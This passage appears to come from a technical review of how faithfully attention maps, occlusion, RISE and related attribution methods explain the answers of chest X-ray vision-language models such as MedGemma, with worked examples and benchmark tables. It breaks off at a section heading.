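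Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, it reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights had therefore captured information about which words matter for the task, but a word can be informative about diabetes without having decided a particular prediction.

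The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and they advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. They defend it as a plausible explanation and a partial view of how the network works. A heatmap beside a diagnosis usually implies the stronger claim that the bright region led to the answer, and both papers give reason to doubt that claim.

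The experiments used small text networks with a single attention layer, so their numbers do not carry over to models with dozens of layers, but the test with equal weights can still be used on those models. If a vision-language model gave the same diagnosis with its attention spread evenly over the image, the original attention map could not explain that diagnosis. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with paired scans, swapping the values changed answers more than swapping the weights, which suggests a similar weakness in attention maps.

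*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered should use methods designed to measure that, such as gradients or the removal of inputs, rather than attention. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the debate unlikely to end soon. Gradient maps are not a reliable standard either, and two maps that agree can both be wrong. Jain and Wallace caution against treating gradients or leave-one-out scores as the ground truth.

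## Which regions change the answer when hidden

Occlusion means hiding part of the image and asking the same question again. It is a more direct test than an attention map of whether a region mattered for the answer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes an early version by Zeiler and Fergus, who covered parts of a picture and observed how the later layers of a network responded. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used occlusion to test whether heatmaps from medical vision-language models highlight the parts of a chest X-ray that the answers depend on.

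### Covering one patch at a time

Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, to match MedGemma's 256 image tokens. They filled one patch with grey, ran the model, restored the patch and moved on to the next. A full map therefore takes 256 runs, plus one with the intact image.

Hiding a patch may weaken an answer without reversing it, so they recorded the change in the answer's margin, which is its lead over the alternative. For a yes-or-no question, one can write the margin m and the effect δ of a patch as

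m = ln(P(answer) ÷ P(alternative))

δ = m with the intact image − m with the patch hidden

A positive δ means that the patch supported the answer, and a negative δ means that it counted against it.

Suppose an X-ray is divided into four patches and the model answers "yes" when asked whether it shows an effusion. The model's margin is 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. A radiologist has drawn a box around the lower left patch.

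| Patch | Margin when hidden | Effect δ | Attention | Rank by effect | Rank by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| Upper right | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Lower left (expert box) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 1 | 4 |
| Lower right | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation ρ compares the two rankings. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With n patches, and d as the difference between a patch's two ranks,

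ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (4 × 15) = −0.8

Ignoring the signs of the effects moves the upper right patch ahead of the upper left and changes ρ to −1. Sadanandan and Behzadan used signed effects for their main results and unsigned effects to compare different kinds of map, so the two sets of correlations are not interchangeable.

The example also shows how a heatmap can mislead. The absolute values of the effects add up to 2.0, and the expert box accounts for 1.2 of that, or 60%, but receives only 15% of the attention. A doctor following the heatmap would look at the upper left of the X-ray, although the answer depended mostly on the lower left.

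### Random masks, deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed hiding about half of the image at a time. They switch each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off at random, enlarge the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shift it slightly, and darken the parts that are off. After repeating this with N masks, they score each pixel λ by

S(λ) ≈ Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ) ÷ (N × E[M])

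Here I ⊙ Mᵢ is the image under mask i, f is the model's score for the answer, Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask i shows pixel λ and 0 if it hides it, and E[M] is the average share of the image left visible. The result is roughly the model's average score over the masks that show that pixel. RISE needs only the model's inputs and output scores. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for another. They also applied the method to a captioning model, making separate maps for the words "horse" and "carriage".

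The same paper introduced two tests for maps made by any method. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and plots the probability of the answer as more of the image disappears. If the map is right, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map gives a large area under the curve.

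Suppose the effects in the four-patch example add up. Deleting patches in the order of the occlusion map lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.88 to 0.69, 0.60 and 0.57. Deleting the last patch, which had counted against the answer, raises it to 0.65. The area under this curve is 0.66. If the patches are deleted in the order of the attention map instead, the probability stays above 0.85 until the lower left patch is deleted, and the area is 0.85.

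On everyday photographs classified by ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.727 on insertion (higher is better). Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. An occlusion map, made by sliding a single blank square over the image, did worse than both, at 0.142 and 0.662. So an occlusion map is an imperfect record of what a model relied on, even when judged by tests that hide pixels.

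These scores also depend on how the researcher hides or restores the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas could lead a classifier to predict "balloon", so they start insertion from a blurred picture. They do not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the main weakness of both tests is that they depend strongly on the chosen fill.

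The two tests can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It prefers deletion because the early steps change the real image only a little, whereas insertion starts from an unrealistic image.

### Why hiding a patch can mislead

Covering a region with a grey rectangle removes information, but it also adds a shape that is rare in training images and, in a dark lung, might even look like disease. The model's answer may therefore change because of the rectangle itself rather than the loss of what it hides.

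*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly labelled a brain MRI scan "tumor". When the researchers blacked out areas unrelated to the tumour, the classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, blacked-out patches pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the patches avoided the centre of the image, where a tumour was most likely to be. An occlusion map of such a classifier would mark harmless tissue as evidence for a tumour.

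A common control is to hide an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) does this with photographs of the retina, asking whether a named region contains hard exudates (fatty deposits). If hiding the named region and hiding a random region of equal area have similar effects, the model is probably just sensitive to missing pixels. The control is needed to interpret results such as one in *CheXthought* (2026), where one model still reported the finding in only 6% of cases after the relevant part of the chest X-ray was blacked out. That would be good evidence of visual grounding if the model still reported most findings when a different area was blacked out, but not if blacking out any area made it report fewer findings.

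Changing the fill can also help, though Sridhar and colleagues found that replacing black with the average pixel value worked inconsistently. They instead corrected the classifier's output, replacing z, the list of scores for a partly hidden image, with Wz + b. They chose W and b so that the corrected prediction matched the one for the intact image as often as possible. This greatly reduced the drift towards one class, but it requires access to the model's scores, which some companies do not provide.

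Another option is to drop a patch altogether. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches, can handle a shorter list without retraining, while convolutional networks cannot because they need a complete grid. Many vision-language models use a transformer as their image encoder, so the same approach could work for them. One would have to remove the patch before the encoder, because the encoder may spread the patch's information to other tokens.

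Patch size also limits what hiding a patch can show. If an X-ray is 40 cm wide, each of 16 columns covers 2.5 cm. A round nodule 1 cm across then fills about an eighth of a patch, so hiding the patch also removes seven times as much surrounding tissue as nodule. A strong effect shows that something in the patch mattered, but not that it was the nodule. If the nodule straddles two patches, each test hides only part of it. An effusion that covers 20 patches may still be obvious when one of them is grey.

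Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears in two places, the weakness Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. For example, if an X-ray shows an effusion on both sides, hiding only one may not change the prediction. Testing pairs of patches would reveal this, but a grid of 256 patches has 32,640 pairs.

RISE handles redundant evidence better because it hides many patches together. Suppose the model's score is 1 if at least one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise, and each patch is visible half the time. Both patches then get a RISE score of 1, while an irrelevant patch gets 0.75 because at least one of the important patches is visible in three quarters of the masks. Other methods can divide credit between such patches arbitrarily. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested a method that searches for the smallest region sufficient for the prediction, and it usually selected only one of two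 equally informative patches.

### MedGemma's attention and the patches that mattered

Sadanandan and Behzadan call a heatmap faithful only if the model uses the image and its attention concentrates on regions that change the prediction when hidden. They tested MedGemma-4B, the chest X-ray model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B on PadChest X-rays that radiologists had marked with boxes.

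They also tested fine-tuned versions of MedGemma. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) describes the training, which rewarded the model for giving the same yes-or-no answer to rephrased versions of a question. The "targeted" version has small add-on weights in layers 15 to 19, and the "full" version has them in all 34 layers.

| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Share of occlusion effect in expert box | Share of attention in expert box |
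|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, targeted | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, full | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

In the original MedGemma, patches that mattered more to the answer tended to receive slightly less attention (95% confidence interval for the correlation, −0.121 to −0.075). Two further versions, apparently fine-tuned on 12,000 examples instead of 500, had similar correlations (−0.115 and −0.145).

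The last two columns show that the original MedGemma's answers depended on the marked area more than its attention heatmap suggests. The expert box contained 14.8% of the occlusion effect but 8.7% of the attention. The difference appeared in every version of MedGemma, and a permutation test gave p < 0.001. So a model can base part of its decision on the right area even when its heatmap mostly highlights other areas.

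Even so, about 85% of the occlusion effect lay outside the box. Some of that may be legitimate, since a radiologist also looks beyond the box, for example to judge the size of the heart. Some may come from misleading cues or from the grey patches themselves. We cannot separate these possibilities using the correlation.

A separate comparison supports the result for attention. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how well MedGemma's attention overlapped with the expert box, then repeated the calculation with misplaced boxes. The overlap score was lowest for the correct box, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a random box of the same size and 0.052 for a random box far away. The order did not depend on their choice of layer, and both fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

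The correlation gives every patch equal weight, so a value near zero doesn't prove that attention missed the decisive patches. If three patches decided an answer and the attention map ranked them at the top but ordered the other 253 at random, the correlation would be only about 0.03, even though the heatmap would be very useful. The box comparisons are therefore needed as well, and they do point to a real mismatch on PadChest.

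### Other maps and other fills

Other kinds of map showed the mismatch too. The next table compares six kinds of map for the original MedGemma with unsigned occlusion effects, which is why raw attention scores −0.263 there and −0.098 above.

| Map | Correlation with unsigned occlusion effect |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 |
| Attention × gradient | −0.243 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 |
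| Winsor-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) | −0.059 |
| RISE | +0.010 |

Integrated gradients has the most negative correlation with the occlusion map, which is surprising for a method whose scores add up to the difference the image makes to the answer. Since several quite different methods also correlate negatively with the occlusion map, the map itself may be partly wrong. In an X-ray, a grey square stands out more against the black background around the body than over grey tissue. If MedGemma's output were sensitive to conspicuous squares, hiding background patches would have large effects even though they contain no evidence, and any map that correctly gave those patches low scores would correlate negatively with the occlusion map.

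Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the test with fills other than grey, and none produced a positive correlation. The grey squares are therefore unlikely to have masked a good match between attention and the decisive patches. The true correlation could still be either negative or close to zero.

The RISE result is also hard to interpret. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the nearly uniform RISE maps to the models' weak response to random masking. But they used 320 masks per image, far fewer than the thousands in the original RISE paper, and with so few masks, random variation can hide real differences between patches. Increasing the number to 1,500 did not change the result, which makes random variation a less likely explanation, though 1,500 is still well below the number in the original paper.

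On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the negative correlations disappeared. Over 300 questions per model about whether a finding was present, the correlations were +0.061 for the original and targeted versions of MedGemma and +0.053 for the full version. Again, less of the attention than of the occlusion effect fell inside the expert box (0.075–0.105 versus 0.100–0.133). The box held more attention than shuffled controls in only 27–33% of cases. Both datasets therefore suggest that MedGemma's attention is a poor guide to its decisions, but only PadChest supports the stronger claim that attention tends to be lower in regions where occlusion changes the answer more.

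### A positive correlation from a model that hardly used the image

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation on PadChest, but this does not show that its heatmap is the most faithful. In related work, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that removing the X-ray left 99.1% of its answers unchanged. For a model like that, hiding a patch produces only tiny fluctuations in the margin, and the correlation ignores their size because it uses ranks. Dividing every effect in the four-patch example by 1,000 would still give a correlation of −0.8.

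Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite the fact that only 0.005 of LLaVA-RAD's occlusion effect falls inside the box as a sign that the model barely uses the image. This is weaker evidence than the test without images, because the share measures where the effect falls, not how large it is. A model could have the same tiny share and still depend heavily on a misleading cue outside the box. The test without images is therefore the better reason to disregard the positive correlation.

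Another experiment suggests that models of this kind need little spatial detail. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout built their own version of LLaVA-Rad and averaged all 1,369 of its image tokens into one before passing it to the language model. Report quality stayed the same. Averaging only 14 randomly chosen tokens worked almost as well. The model could therefore write equally good reports without separate tokens for separate parts of the image. It may still have used the image, because a single averaged token can carry information about the whole X-ray.

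A model can learn to answer every rewording of a question in the same way by relying less on the image. The fully fine-tuned version of MedGemma kept up to 77.9% of its answers when the image was missing. In *PSF-Med* (2026), an earlier paper by Sadanandan and Behzadan, full fine-tuning made answers the most stable under rewording but left accuracy on PadChest at 40.0%, compared with 82.1% for the targeted version. Yet the full version has the largest share of occlusion effect in the expert box, so a model can depend more on the right area and still give the wrong answer more often.

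Qwen3-VL showed the reverse of MedGemma's pattern. The expert boxes received 19.8% of Qwen3-VL's attention but accounted for only 3.1% of the occlusion effect, so its heatmap would make the answer look better supported than it was. Its figures are less comparable with MedGemma's because Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Qwen3-VL on a coarser grid of 8 × 8 patches to save memory.

### CheXagent on two datasets

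CheXagent-2-3b, another vision-language model specialised in chest X-rays, does not expose its attention to the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore hid either the whole expert box or a random region of the same size, and compared how far the margin fell in each case.

On PadChest, hiding the expert box lowered the margin by only 0.038 more than hiding the random region (confidence interval −0.025 to 0.100), so the box had no clear effect of its own. On VinDr-CXR, the difference was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blur. If these margins are log odds, as in the four-patch example, the odds of the model's answer were half as high after blurring the finding as after blurring a random region.

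A grey rectangle can resemble the cloudy areas that radiologists call opacities. If that resemblance had caused the effect, blurring the region instead should have weakened it, but the effect grew.

Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that CheXagent uses the marked region when the annotation style is familiar, and they describe VinDr-CXR as familiar to the model. That is plausible, but the datasets may also differ in the findings asked about and in how tightly radiologists drew the boxes. A loose box contains a lot of normal tissue, and hiding a box that misses part of the finding leaves some evidence visible. Whatever the reason, testing on only one dataset would have given the wrong impression of the other. The CheXagent results also show that a medical vision-language model's answers can depend on the right region, even when no heatmap is available to display it.

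### Do ordinary classifiers pass?

Sadanandan and Behzadan used Grad-CAM maps from two chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, as controls to show that their tests could identify a good map. They report that both classifiers pass on every metric, and conclude that the failure is specific to heatmaps from vision-language models.

The DenseNet scores do not support such a sharp contrast. The table shows results on 643 CheXlocalize cases in which radiologists had traced the findings. Pixel average precision measures how consistently the map ranks pixels inside the expert mask above those outside it. The "gap" columns show how far the scores exceed those for shuffled masks.

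| Map | Brightest point in mask | Gap | Share of map in mask | Pixel average precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (targeted), attention | 21.0% | 12.0 points | 0.189 | 0.264 | 0.107 |
| MedGemma, attention × gradient | 39.7% | 17.1 points | 0.176 | 0.279 | 0.103 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 37.5% | 12.5 points | 0.209 | 0.306 | 0.074 |

DenseNet has higher pixel average precision than these two MedGemma maps, but its advantage over shuffled masks is smaller. The share of its map inside the mask is 0.209, slightly below the 0.214 for the full version of MedGemma's attention. On the brightest-point test, DenseNet scored lower than both the full version's attention (42.9%) and attention multiplied by gradients (51% at best).

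DenseNet clearly beats the weaker maps. The brightest point of the original MedGemma's attention fell inside the mask 7.2% of the time, while LLaVA-RAD scored 0.2% and Qwen3-VL 0%. But Sadanandan and Behzadan count DenseNet as passing because it scores higher with the real masks than with shuffled ones, by statistically reliable margins. Some of MedGemma's margins on the same images are at least as large, so its best maps would probably pass by that standard too.

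The insertion test does not separate DenseNet from the vision-language models any better. Restoring pixels in the order of DenseNet's map gave an area of 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order, a gain of 0.024 (p < 0.0001). For the vision-language models, the map order differed from random by at most 0.024 in either direction. The best of them may therefore have gained as much as DenseNet, though not as reliably.

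The main gap in the controls is that the published correlations between heatmap and occlusion effect cover only vision-language models. We therefore don't know whether DenseNet's Grad-CAM map would correlate positively with its own occlusion map. If that correlation were also negative, the procedure would probably be at fault, whereas a positive correlation would make the case against MedGemma's heatmaps much stronger.

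There is still a technical reason to expect Grad-CAM to be more closely tied to a DenseNet's answer than attention is to a vision-language model's. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, explain that this network averages a grid of features and then applies one linear step. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map M for a finding satisfies

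Σ M(u, v) = H × W × (z − b)

where the sum runs over all cells of the H × W grid, z is the score for the finding and b is a constant. With a 10 × 10 grid, a cell with a value of 50 adds exactly 0.5 to the score. Attention weights have no such relation to the final answer, because value vectors and many later layers come between them. The link for DenseNet is exact only at its last grid, however. A cell there also contains information from neighbouring parts of the X-ray, so hiding the pixels beneath it can have a different effect.

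In a DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained themselves, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the expert mask for 54.1% of 827 findings from CheXlocalize. The other DenseNet scored well below that, at 37.5% on a similar set of images, so a comparison between classifiers and vision-language models depends a good deal on the choice of classifier. On the 520 findings that separate radiologists had also marked, Chapagai's network scored 57.5% and the radiologists 88.8%.

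Even a map tied this closely to the score does not show whether the answer is correct. In this study, between 47% and 66% of the two classifiers' reported findings were false positives, depending on the classifier and hospital. DenseNet's maps were concentrated on the chest whether the finding was correct or false. At two hospitals in Vietnam, 56.6% of DenseNet's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the maps most concentrated on the chest lowered it only to 50.3%.

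## Removing the finding, and asking the model to mark its evidence

A counterfactual edit redraws the area of a finding as it might look without the finding, instead of covering it with a grey square. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such edits to collect questions for which they could tell, at least roughly, which region the answer depended on. They then tested whether attribution maps highlight that region, and whether a model can mark it when asked.

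### Three conditions for keeping a case

The questions come from three public chest X-ray datasets with expert boxes: ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. Each question asks whether there is evidence of a finding that the experts marked, so the correct answer is always "yes".

The editor is RadEdit, a diffusion model for chest X-rays that *RadEdit* (2023) introduced for stress-testing medical image models. It takes an X-ray, a mask and a short text, and redraws the masked area to match the text. For a question about an effusion, a case has to meet three conditions:

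1. The vision-language model answers "yes" to the original X-ray.
2. RadEdit redraws the inside of the expert box with the text "No effusion", and the model now answers "no".
3. RadEdit redraws everything outside the box instead, once with the same text and once with "No abnormality". The model still answers "yes" both times.

The second condition shows that the answer depended on something in the box. The third excludes models that change their answer after any edit.

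Xiong and colleagues applied the conditions to six open models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of Gemma 3, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma 1.5. Each model answered 6,170 questions twice, once with a plain yes or no and once after reasoning step by step. The counts of discarded cases below are calculated from the paper's percentages and rounded.

| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
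| All answers | 37,020 | 37,020 |
| Discarded because the answer was wrong | 18,900 (51%) | 16,000 (43%) |
| Discarded after an edit test | 16,200 (44%) | 19,000 (51%) |
| Kept | 1,880 (5%) | 2,060 (6%) |

The paper gives only a combined count of the cases lost in the two edit tests, so we can't tell how many answers failed to flip and how many flipped after a background edit. The 3,940 remaining cases form a benchmark called MedGround-Bench.

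A model that always answered "yes" would always meet the first condition and never meet the second. Gemma3-4B may have been close to this on ImaGenome, where it answered 84.7% of the questions correctly but only 3.5% of those correct answers passed the edit tests. MedGemma-4B was correct less often (57.9%), but 34% of its correct answers passed.

### What the selection leaves out

The 5% does not estimate how often models rely on the right region. An answer may stay the same because RadEdit left traces of the finding, or because the evidence extends beyond the box, as it does for an enlarged heart. The model's margin may also have been too large for the edit to reverse. A fall in the margin from 5 to 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so the case is not counted, although the effect is ten times as large as a fall from 0.2 to −0.2, which changes the answer and can let the case count.

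The conditions also favour large regions. On ImaGenome, 27.8% of the original questions involved more than two anatomical regions, compared with 44.7% of the cases that remained. The remaining cases include no wrong answers, which are where a doctor might most need to know what misled the model.

The most serious gap in MedGround-Bench is that it excludes cases where a model relies on a misleading cue outside the expert box. If a model reports a pneumothorax because it detects a chest tube outside the box, redrawing the inside of the box leaves the answer unchanged, so the case is dropped. In every remaining case, the region that the answer depended on is also where experts marked the finding. A separate network that detected findings perfectly could therefore get a perfect score, even if it had no connection to the model's decision. MedGround-Bench can show that a method misses the decision-relevant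 region, but a high score can't show that the method would reveal a model's reliance on a chest tube.

### Scores for 11 attribution methods

The table gives scores for direct answers, in per cent, averaged over the six models. The last row is MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method.

| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Recall, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 19.1 |
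| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 99.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 80.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 | 65.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| Prompting for boxes | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 17.7 |
| Prompting for words, then MedSAM | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 74.6 |
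| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 36.7 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 24.2 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 80.1 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the answer's score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. RISE had only 64 masks per image.

Step-by-step reasoning did not help the existing methods. With it, the maps had to account for the probability of the whole written reply, and many scores fell. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM++ dropped from 30.5% to 23.7%, while MedFocus kept most of its score (53.0%).

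Some of the low scores come from the way Xiong and colleagues turned maps into boxes. They kept roughly the brightest tenth of each map and drew boxes around the bright patches. If the expert region covers 39% of the image, a tenth of the image lying entirely inside that region has an IoU of only about 0.26, unless the boxes enlarge the selected area. When they chose the brightness cut-off separately for each model, the average over all three datasets rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. MedFocus, which needs no cut-off, scored 37.9%.

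### A box around the whole image

A method can get a respectable IoU without locating anything. Suppose that the expert region covers a share *a* of the image, and that the method always draws a box around the whole image:

recall = a ÷ a = 1

precision = a ÷ 1 = a

IoU = a ÷ 1 = a

If the expert region covers 40% of the image, a box around the whole image has an IoU of 0.40. Suppose another method marks only the small opacity that determined the answer, which covers 4% of the image and lies inside the expert region. Its precision is 1, but its IoU is 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10, a quarter of the box's score.

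Gradient-weighted attention scores like a box around the whole image. Its recall is 99.9% on ImaGenome and 100% on the other two datasets, and its IoU nearly equals its precision on all three. Whole-image boxes would give these results if the expert regions covered about 39% of the image on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDr-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR. Xiong and colleagues do not report a whole-image baseline, so gradient-weighted attention's scores are the best available substitute.

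Averaged over all 1,880 cases, this substitute, a box around everything, has an IoU of about 26%. The three maps with an adjusted cut-off scored between 25% and 26%, so the adjustment only brought them level with the box. Their precision was higher, at 31–38%, which means they contained some information about the location.

### MedFocus

MedFocus chooses from a short list of named regions, which avoids both the fixed cut-off and the whole-image box. It blacks out each region in turn and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes, which is in effect occlusion that follows the anatomy instead of a grid.

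The list has 11 regions, including each lung, the heart's outline and the two lower corners of the lungs. To find them in a new X-ray, MedFocus starts from a normal X-ray on which their positions are known. It treats brightness as mass and looks for the cheapest way to move the mass of the normal image onto the new one. If Tᵢⱼ is the mass moved from pixel i to pixel j, and dᵢⱼ the distance between them, it minimises

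Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ² Tᵢⱼ + λ₁ KL(mass sent ‖ normal X-ray) + λ₂ KL(mass received ‖ new X-ray)

The two KL terms penalise a mismatch in total mass without forbidding it, because disease changes how bright tissue looks. An effusion, for example, turns part of a dark lung white. The pixels that receive most of the left lung's mass mark the left lung in the new X-ray, and MedSAM then refines the outline.

MedFocus next blacks out the box around each region, and also four pairs such as both lungs together. It does not ask the model for a new answer. It keeps the original reply, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and adds up how much less likely each token has become:

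Δ(c) = Σₜ max(0, ln p(yₜ | original X-ray) − ln p(yₜ | X-ray without region c))

Both probabilities also depend on the question and on the tokens before yₜ. Tokens that become more likely count as zero. MedFocus returns the region or pair with the largest Δ as the explanation. If no region lowers the probability of the reply by more than a quarter, it returns the whole image instead.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90. Blacking out the heart lowers it to 0.80, the left lung to 0.30 and both lungs to 0.15. Δ is then ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80) = 0.12 for the heart, ln 3 = 1.10 for the left lung and ln 6 = 1.79 for both lungs, so MedFocus reports both lungs, even if the effusion is only on the left.

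In the benchmark, MedFocus beats the near-whole-image boxes of gradient-weighted attention by 15 points on ImaGenome, 7 on VinDr-CXR and 10 on PadChest-GR. Xiong and colleagues also checked, on a subset of cases, whether its regions matter more than others of the same size. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when they blacked out the chosen region and 0.57 when they blacked out a box of equal size elsewhere. Part of this difference comes from the method itself, because MedFocus picks the region whose removal causes the largest drop.

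The ImaGenome test gives MedFocus an advantage, because the dataset ties findings to anatomical regions and MedFocus chooses among 11 of those regions, while the other methods had to find the boxes without such a list. The comparison does not include a baseline that always answers "both lungs", which would show how much the list contributes, particularly as 767 of the 804 ImaGenome cases involve the lungs.

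The same list prevents MedFocus from marking anything small. On VinDr-CXR, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 16%, and occlusion scores almost as well (13.6% against 14.9%). In an example with a lung nodule, MedFocus marked lung-sized areas for all four models shown, which is little help to a doctor who already suspects a nodule.

In a long reply, small changes can also add up to a large Δ. If a reply has 100 tokens and blacking out a region lowers the log-probability of half of them by 0.01 each, Δ is 0.5, which is enough to count as dependence on the region. For a one-word answer, the same Δ would require a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.55. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus rarely fell back on the whole image when models reasoned step by step. They suggest that reasoning makes models rely more on the anatomy, but the length of the replies could produce the same pattern.

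Surprisingly, blacking out a region worked better than editing it realistically. When MedFocus used RadEdit to replace the regions with healthy tissue, its average IoU fell from 37.9% to 32.3%. Xiong and colleagues think blacking out the whole box removes more of the surrounding evidence. The comparison with equal-sized boxes suggests that the effect is not mainly due to disturbance from the black boxes themselves.

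### Asking the model to mark its evidence

A user of a commercial model usually can't read its attention weights or calculate gradients, but can ask what it based its answer on. Xiong and colleagues tested this with a prompt that begins "Identify the local evidence in the image that supports the answer" and asks for box coordinates.

The models' boxes matched the verified regions poorly. Their IoU with those regions was 8.2% on ImaGenome, 2.5% on VinDr-CXR and 7.6% on PadChest-GR, and they covered only 12–18% of the regions. On ImaGenome their precision was 15%, whereas boxes placed at random would have a precision of about 39%, because the regions cover about that share of the image.

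This is strong evidence against showing such boxes to doctors, but weaker evidence about whether the models can report what their answers depended on. To do well here, a model has to both identify the evidence and write correct coordinates for it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, tested only the ability to write coordinates, by asking models to box a named organ, such as the liver. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mean IoU of 0.11 and MedGemma-4B 0.05, while a fixed box in the centre of the image scored 0.10. Both models are also in MedGround-Bench. If they can't box a named organ, they will fail to box their evidence even when they can identify it.

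The prompt format may have made matters worse because it specifies the order of the coordinates but not their scale. A model that learned to write coordinates from 0 to 1,000 could put a sensible box outside an image only 224 pixels wide, unless the researchers converted the numbers.

To get around the coordinates, Xiong and colleagues also asked the models to name the relevant regions in words and used the words to prompt MedSAM. The scores rose sharply:

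| Dataset | Written boxes, IoU | Words and MedSAM, IoU | Words and MedSAM, precision | Gradient-weighted attention, IoU and precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 8.2% | 37.6% | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| VinDr-CXR | 2.5% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| PadChest-GR | 7.6% | 21.8% | 23.2% | 22.7% |

Most of the rise from 8.2% to 37.6% could come simply from marking a much larger area, so it doesn't show that the models could identify what their answers depended on and only lacked a way to draw it. As the last column shows, words and MedSAM together had a lower IoU on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR than boxes that cover practically the whole image. On VinDr-CXR their IoU was higher than that of the boxes, but by less than a point.

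The masks contain some information about location. Their precision is 7 points higher than that of the near-whole-image boxes on ImaGenome, but only 1.4 points higher on VinDr-CXR and 0.5 on PadChest-GR. Even this advantage need not reflect any insight into the decision. A model asked about a lung disease can name "the lungs" without using the X-ray, just as a textbook description of an eosinophil can be accurate without reflecting how a model recognised the cell. It is also unclear how the words became a mask, because the paper does not explain where MedSAM's box came from. If the box was larger than necessary, that alone would produce high recall.

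One control would be to repeat the request with the X-ray missing or swapped. If the model named the same regions, it would be drawing on general knowledge about the disease. A harder test would use cases where the model's answer depended on something other than the finding, such as a chest tube. If the model marked the edge of the lung instead of the tube, it would be showing where a pneumothorax usually is, not the evidence it used. MedGround-Bench can't be used for this test because its conditions remove those cases.

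### Boxes from larger models

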